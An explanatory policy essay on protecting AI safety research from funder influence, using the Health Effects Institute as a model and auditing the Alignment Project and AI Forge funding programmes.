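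In 1977 the US Congress required vehicle makers to show that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks. Regulators and companies were unlikely to trust each other's studies, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, and agreed to share its costs about equally. The companies divide their half roughly according to sales. HEI's core budget has been about $10 million a year, close to what the AI Safety Fund started with in total.

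HEI keeps its sponsors away from the research in stages:

1. The sponsors and others suggest topics while HEI draws up its five-year plan.
2. A board of directors, whose members work for neither side, appoints two scientific committees. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired the first board.
3. The research committee settles the questions, chooses the teams and follows their work.
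4. The review committee, which has had no part in choosing or supervising a study, assesses the final report.
5. HEI publishes the report with the review committee's commentary, whatever the result.

Scientists who picked a project and supervised it for three years want it to have been worthwhile. The separate review committee guards against this bias, which has nothing to do with companies. The Alignment Project keeps its research sponsors off the final panel for a similar reason when choosing projects, while HEI also separates these roles when judging results.

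HEI's best-known work is its reanalysis of the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993) reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. When EPA used the study to support stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. It then asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis.

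HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which got full access to the records without making them public. The team checked the data against the original documents, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical models. Its 2000 report put the difference at 28% instead of 26%. It also found that the risk was greater for people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide might explain part of the pattern in a larger companion study. A company-funded team that reached the same conclusion might have convinced the industry but few others, and the industry would have doubted a team picked by EPA.

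HEI has also published results that were awkward for regulators. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated the estimates in an HEI study of 90 cities. The corrected analysis roughly halved the estimated effect of particles on daily deaths, from 0.41% to 0.21% for each increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre. HEI had the new analyses reviewed, then published them. In 2015 it reported that rats breathing exhaust from modern diesel engines for most of their lives had not developed lung cancer from it.

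HEI has critics on both sides. Some Republicans in Congress never accepted a reanalysis of data they could not see, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed EPA for the records. Critics of industry have more reason to object to HEI's caution. In 1999 an HEI panel judged the existing studies of diesel workers too weak to use in calculating how much cancer a given exposure would cause. The panel may well have been right, but demanding better evidence also delays regulation, and another HEI panel did not find newer studies good enough until 2015.

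### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Six Cities reanalysis took about three years, and the research on modern diesel engines took about ten. Old engines stay on the road for decades, so slow research on them is still useful. But an AI developer may replace a model before an institute has finished inviting proposals. An AI version of HEI would need to have research teams under contract and tests written before a model is released, so that work could start within days of the release.

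The structure of the Health Effects Institute protects money and scientific judgement, but its founders did not have to protect access to what its researchers studied. Researchers can buy a diesel engine, and no manufacturer can change the outdoor air after seeing the results. A closed AI model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it. An AI institute would therefore have to negotiate access for all its researchers before taking any developer's money.

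HEI's two sponsors, EPA and the manufacturers, also watch each other, since each would have reason to complain if the other captured the institute. Governments are a less reliable check on AI developers, because many also want their national AI industry to win. DARPA's guide to AI Forge, for instance, describes a future of "American AI dominance" built on secure and reliable systems. A government can want both dominance and honest tests, but it may be slow to publicise a bad result about a national champion. Adding foreign governments, insurers or large customers as sponsors would help, since a model's failure would hurt them.

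Finally, vehicle makers had a legal duty to investigate their emissions, whereas AI developers have joined most comparable schemes voluntarily. There are also fewer AI developers than there were vehicle makers. If five developers split the industry's half of the budget equally and one left after a bad report, the institute would lose 10% of its funding and perhaps all access to that company's models.

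### Separating the money from the choice of projects

In a blind pool, researchers do not know which companies contributed, and the companies do not know which projects were chosen. Researchers therefore cannot try to please the company that paid, and the company cannot reward a friendly laboratory. This secrecy is hard to maintain because companies like to announce their donations, universities announce their awards, and in a pool with three contributors everyone can make a good guess about who paid. A team that needs special access must also tell the developer what it plans to do. Blinding therefore works best for theory and for research on open-weight models.

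Under a compulsory levy, companies can't threaten to stop giving. Since April 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers into a fund for research, prevention and treatment. UK Research and Innovation manages the fifth that goes to research. Contributions were previously voluntary, so companies could stop giving if researchers criticised them.

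If a similar levy on AI took 0.1% of revenue, a developer with £2 billion of sales in Britain would pay £2 million a year, enough for four awards of the Alignment Project's average size. The company could not withhold the money after an unflattering paper. It could still lobby ministers over the rate and what counts as safety research, and the government could divert the money. The levy would not give anyone access to a model unless the law that created it also required that.

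A research group can protect itself by taking money from several funders. If a group with an income of £1 million caps funding from any one developer at £200,000, losing that developer means losing at most two postdocs at £100,000 each. If the developer supplied £600,000, the group might have to close. The cap should include credits and computing time. Money from other funders cannot replace access to a closed model.

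### Separating access from the developer

An independent access board would decide which researchers may use a closed model and for what. The Yale Open Data Access Project is a working example from medicine. Since 2014, Johnson & Johnson has let the project make the final decision on requests for its clinical trial data. The company helps fund the project but cannot turn down a researcher Yale has approved.

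A board for AI would need security specialists as well as scientists, since some tests could help criminals. It could take a developer's objections in writing, approve requests with conditions, and publish how many it refused and why. Developers now judge both whether a request is safe and whether it is welcome, and a board would separate those two powers.

Maintaining access after approval is the harder problem. Once Yale has approved a request, the researcher can count on the data because the trial is finished, whereas a developer has to keep a model running throughout the study. An access board therefore needs its own engineer to check the service and a penalty that the developer has accepted in advance. It also needs income that does not depend on approving few requests. A developer might prefer such a board to dozens of separate negotiations with universities, which gives a group of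 funders something to offer in return.

### Making influence easier to see

Preregistration means recording the question, method and analysis before collecting the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart and lung trials from before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

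Preregistration makes it harder for anyone, including a sponsor, to drop an inconvenient measure unnoticed. It doesn't prevent a bad choice of question. In AI research it has an unusual drawback, because a developer that reads a public plan can train its model to do well on the test. To prevent this, the group can deposit the plan with a dated record and keep it private until it has collected the data. The group should also state in the plan what it will do if the developer retires the model.

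An outside observer can report pressure that never appears in a contract, as the observer of Meta's election studies did. Someone other than the developer should pay the observer, who needs the right to attend meetings and publish without approval. At an assumed £60 an hour, 500 hours of observation would cost £30,000, or 6% of a £500,000 award. That is too much for most grants but reasonable for a large project inside a company. The observer will still miss conversations between the developer's staff and data that nobody mentions.

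Public registers let outsiders see who has agreed to what. Since 2013, US drug and device companies have had to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and anyone can search those reports. American universities have long had to report large gifts and contracts from foreign sources. No similar federal register covers an American developer's gifts to a computer science department, so a university may have to disclose a large gift from a foreign AI company but not an equal one from OpenAI.

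A useful register of AI research agreements would list the parties, the value of any money and credits, the model access provided, any right to review papers, and the grounds for ending the arrangement. Universities could remove security details. The register would still omit verbal promises of future money and hints about jobs, and some readers would treat every entry as proof of bias. But a researcher about to sign a bad clause because "everyone accepts it" could check whether that was true.

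### Donor pressure and the Donovan dispute

Universities have their own reasons to keep developers happy, even though they often present themselves as protectors of independence. A university president may be asking a company to fund a building while a doctoral student is testing that company's model.

In December 2023 Joan Donovan, who had led research on online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School, accused the university of ending her project to protect its relationship with donors linked to Meta. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, had pledged $500 million to Harvard in December 2021 to create the Kempner Institute. Donovan said that the school's attitude to her had changed in autumn 2021, after a former Facebook executive challenged her at a donor meeting where she discussed leaked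 Facebook documents.

Harvard called the allegations of donor interference false. It said that the Kennedy School requires a faculty member to lead each research project, that Donovan was staff rather than faculty, and that the school had tried to find a faculty member to take on the project. It also said it had offered her a part-time teaching post, which she declined. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any part in her departure. *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported in 2024 that some former colleagues disputed parts of Donovan's account. By then, a Harvard laboratory had opened an archive of the leaked documents to researchers.

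The public evidence does not establish that the donation affected the decision. The timing is suggestive, but Harvard's explanation could apply to any project led by a member of staff. A record of earlier cases could help to show whether Harvard had applied the rule consistently. Donovan's position was weak either way, because a researcher who needs a professor's sponsorship can lose a project even if nobody objects to its findings.

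To prepare for such disputes, a university should give fundraisers no say over the appointments or projects of people who study a donor. Before the university closes a project critical of a donor, someone outside the school should review the decision, and the researcher should receive dated written reasons. These steps would protect researchers if a dean acts dishonestly, and would give an honest dean equal protection against false accusations.

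### Conflict-of-interest committees and staff who leave

Most conflict-of-interest committees look at individuals. American rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH, require researchers to disclose payments from a publicly traded company and shares in it if they are worth more than $5,000, and any shares in a private company. The university then decides whether the interest could affect the research. It may require the researcher to disclose the interest in papers, change their role, or make them sell the shares. The rules do not cover all AI research, but a university can apply the same thresholds to all its researchers.

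A committee that reviews only individuals' conflicts of interest would have had little to review in the Harvard dispute, in which the alleged conflict was the institution's. To review institutional conflicts, the committee needs members from outside the university, because every employee's salary depends on the university's finances. The committee should see gifts, investments in developers and negotiations for new funding, including those that the fundraising office considers confidential.

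Consultancies need tighter limits than the usual disclosure forms impose. Many American universities let professors spend about a day a week on outside work. Klyman and colleagues reported a company salary of $335,000 a year. At that rate, one day a week would pay $67,000 a year, or 59% of an average computer science professor's pay. Even after disclosing that income, a professor may not want to lose it.

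A sensible rule would bar anyone who consults for a developer, owns shares in it or works there part-time from leading a study of its models, analysing the data or deciding what to publish. That person could still advise the team, and the paper would disclose the tie. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked with developers, so a total ban would exclude useful expertise. An adviser can explain how a model works without controlling the study.

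Dual posts are the hardest to manage, because a professor employed half-time by a developer has two employers with different rules on secrecy and inventions. The university should see the company contract before approving the post. The professor's students need a second supervisor with no tie to the company, who can speak for them if the company objects to a thesis chapter.

Universities cannot stop people from taking better-paid jobs and should not try. The risk arises while a researcher is still writing about a possible employer. US federal officials must generally stay out of matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job. A university could ask researchers to tell the research office when serious job talks begin, and have a colleague take over the final analysis and correspondence with the developer. Students should be able to report these talks in confidence, since people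 will mostly hide their job applications if a rule reveals every one.

### Auditing the Alignment Project

The tables below check two live programmes against the four decisions in the definition of independence. A term missing from a programme's public documents may well exist in a signed agreement, so the last column lists questions for applicants to ask. These questions are not evidence that a developer has influenced anything.

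The first table uses the first-round rules in AISI's answers to applicants and AISI's application guidance, both from 2025.

| Decision | What published terms guarantee | What they leave to discretion | What they do not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Applicants propose projects; AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage | Each funder may score applications by its own criteria | The criteria, and when a funder must stand aside |
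| Method | Applicants write the research plan | Research sponsors advise on scope and method | Whether a developer may read a plan to test its own model |
| Continuation | A formal review if the university cannot finish | Whether the university has a valid reason; any extra money | Which funders take part in these decisions |
| Publication | No general right to publish | Restrictions, set case by case | The restrictions in individual awards |

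The programme does best at keeping developers out of the choice of research question, because it accepts ideas outside its published priorities. It judges projects partly on how they fit "industry or regulatory needs". A developer that scored applications could interpret this criterion in its own favour, but a study that helped a regulator could also meet it, even if a company would hate the study.

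The gap under method is easier to overlook. If a developer in the coalition can read a proposal to test its model for deception, it learns what the test will look like months before the research begins. AISI's conflict-of-interest checks may already prevent this. The published guidance mentions the checks but doesn't explain what they involve, so an applicant planning such a test should ask who will see the full proposal.

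AISI also requires applicants to declare any co-funding, so it could easily publish which projects have additional money or credits from a developer.

Publication is the weakest row. Case-by-case rules give a university little to rely on in a dispute, though they can be reasonable in a programme that funds both mathematics and security research. A standard right to publish, with listed exceptions for dangerous details, would give researchers certainty and still allow for differences between projects.

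### Auditing AI Forge

The second table draws on GovSignals' answers to applicants, mostly about the first cycle.

| Decision | What published terms guarantee | What they leave to discretion | What they do not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Universities propose projects within a published list of challenges | The Governing Council chooses among them | The council's members and their voting rules |
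| Method | A university leads each project | Riverside Research approves outside partners; changes to the team need approval | How far researchers can inspect each model, and who can refuse a test |
| Continuation | Awards run for 12 months; universities may apply again | Whether a later cycle includes a suitable challenge | What happens if a company withdraws its model |
| Publication | Work must meet "Fundamental Research" requirements; open-source release expected | Licences other than Apache 2.0 need government approval | The publication clause in the subcontract |

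The main uncertainty is the role of companies in selecting projects. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, a diagram by the programme's manager, Marge (2026), labels the frontier companies as a scientific advisory board and shows a separate Governing Council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead. An advisory board would normally have no vote, but its advice could cover anything from the wording of a challenge to the merits of a particular team, and applicants need to know which.

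Companies also supply resources for the projects. Marge's diagram includes credits for frontier models among the programme's resources, and its list of benefits includes early releases of software and a pool of talent. None of this is improper, since the programme openly aims to connect the two sides. According to its guide, DARPA wants to create ways for frontier companies to invest in the research. But a project that shows a company's model to be unsafe may be very valuable to the government and give the company little reason to invest, so the council should not treat company interest as a measure of success.

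Some of the first-cycle challenges needed little from developers. One was to find the cause of a failure after a long series of interactions "without access to model internals". A university that solved it could keep using the method through an ordinary account after its award ended. When a challenge requires a company's cooperation, the university can do less of the work once the company loses interest.

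AI Forge may be better than the Alignment Project on publication, because DARPA described the planned work in its June request for information as fundamental research, which the agency normally does not review before publication. But in the same request, DARPA asked universities which government terms slow down their contracts, and gave publication restrictions as an example. The terms of the subcontract will determine whether publication is restricted.

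GovSignals says its platform will hold a public record of project details and demonstrated results. The programme could make that record more useful by adding the council's membership, the votes from which members recused themselves, and the model access each team received.

### What a funder can measure each year

Published rules show what a developer may do, but a funder also needs to know what happens in practice. It can collect most of the figures it needs from its grantees' annual reports.

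Suppose a funder has made 20 awards of £500,000. Developers supplied £2 million of the £10 million in cash, spread evenly across the awards, and another £1 million in model credits. The teams made 16 requests for more access than an ordinary account provides. Developers granted ten in full and two in part, refused three and did not answer one. They promised a year of access for each of the 12 requests they granted. Fourteen projects have ended, 11 of them at least a year ago.

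| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income from developers, including credits | £3 million of £11 million | 27% |
| Access requests refused or unanswered | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Promised months of access lost | 9 of 144 | 6% |
| Typical time in prepublication review | Median of 12 papers | 26 days |
| Reviews longer than 30 days | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Projects with a public report a year after ending | 9 of 11 | 82% |
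| Funding and access agreements made public | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Researchers who joined a developer they had studied | 4 of 60 | 7% |

Developers supply 27% of income if the funder counts both cash and credits, and 20% if it counts only cash. The share differs greatly between laboratories. If four projects received all the credits, each got £250,000 in credits and £100,000 in developer cash. Developers would then have supplied 47% of those four projects' resources and 20% of the other projects'. The funder should review those four first, particularly if they study the model that the credits pay for.

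Averages can also mislead about review times. The 12 papers spent 9, 12, 14, 18, 21, 25, 27, 30, 30, 30, 74 and 118 days with sponsors. Ten of the reviews finished within 30 days, but the other two raise the mean to 34, which makes reviews look slightly late in general. The 74-day review might have included a legitimate extension for a patent. The 118-day review exceeded even the 90 days that the University of California's rules would allow, so the funder should find out what the sponsor objected to.

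When calculating the publication rate, the funder should count only projects that have had enough time to publish. Ten of the 14 finished projects (71%) have published something, but three of the 14 ended within the past year. Of the 11 older projects, two have published nothing. The funder should ask both teams for a short report and an explanation, since a missing paper would look the same in the table whether the lead researcher was on parental leave or a sponsor disliked the result.

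With so few requests, a large difference in refusal rates can arise by chance. Suppose that five of the 16 access requests came from teams that had previously published something unflattering about the developer, and that developers refused two of those five and one of the other 11. The refusal rates would be 40% and 9%, but if the three refusals had fallen at random, at least two would have gone to the critical teams about 21% of the time. Before accusing anyone of retaliation, the funder should ask for the reasons and combine several years of figures. Several funders could reach a reliable answer sooner by pooling their records.

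The figures can also improve when the underlying problem has not. A developer can grant every request but provide very little, so the funder should count partial access and lost months separately. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, which would lower the refusal rate even as the problem gets worse. Once a year, somebody outside the grants team should ask each lead researcher in confidence whether the group dropped or softened a research question because of a developer. The funder should publish the number who answer yes.
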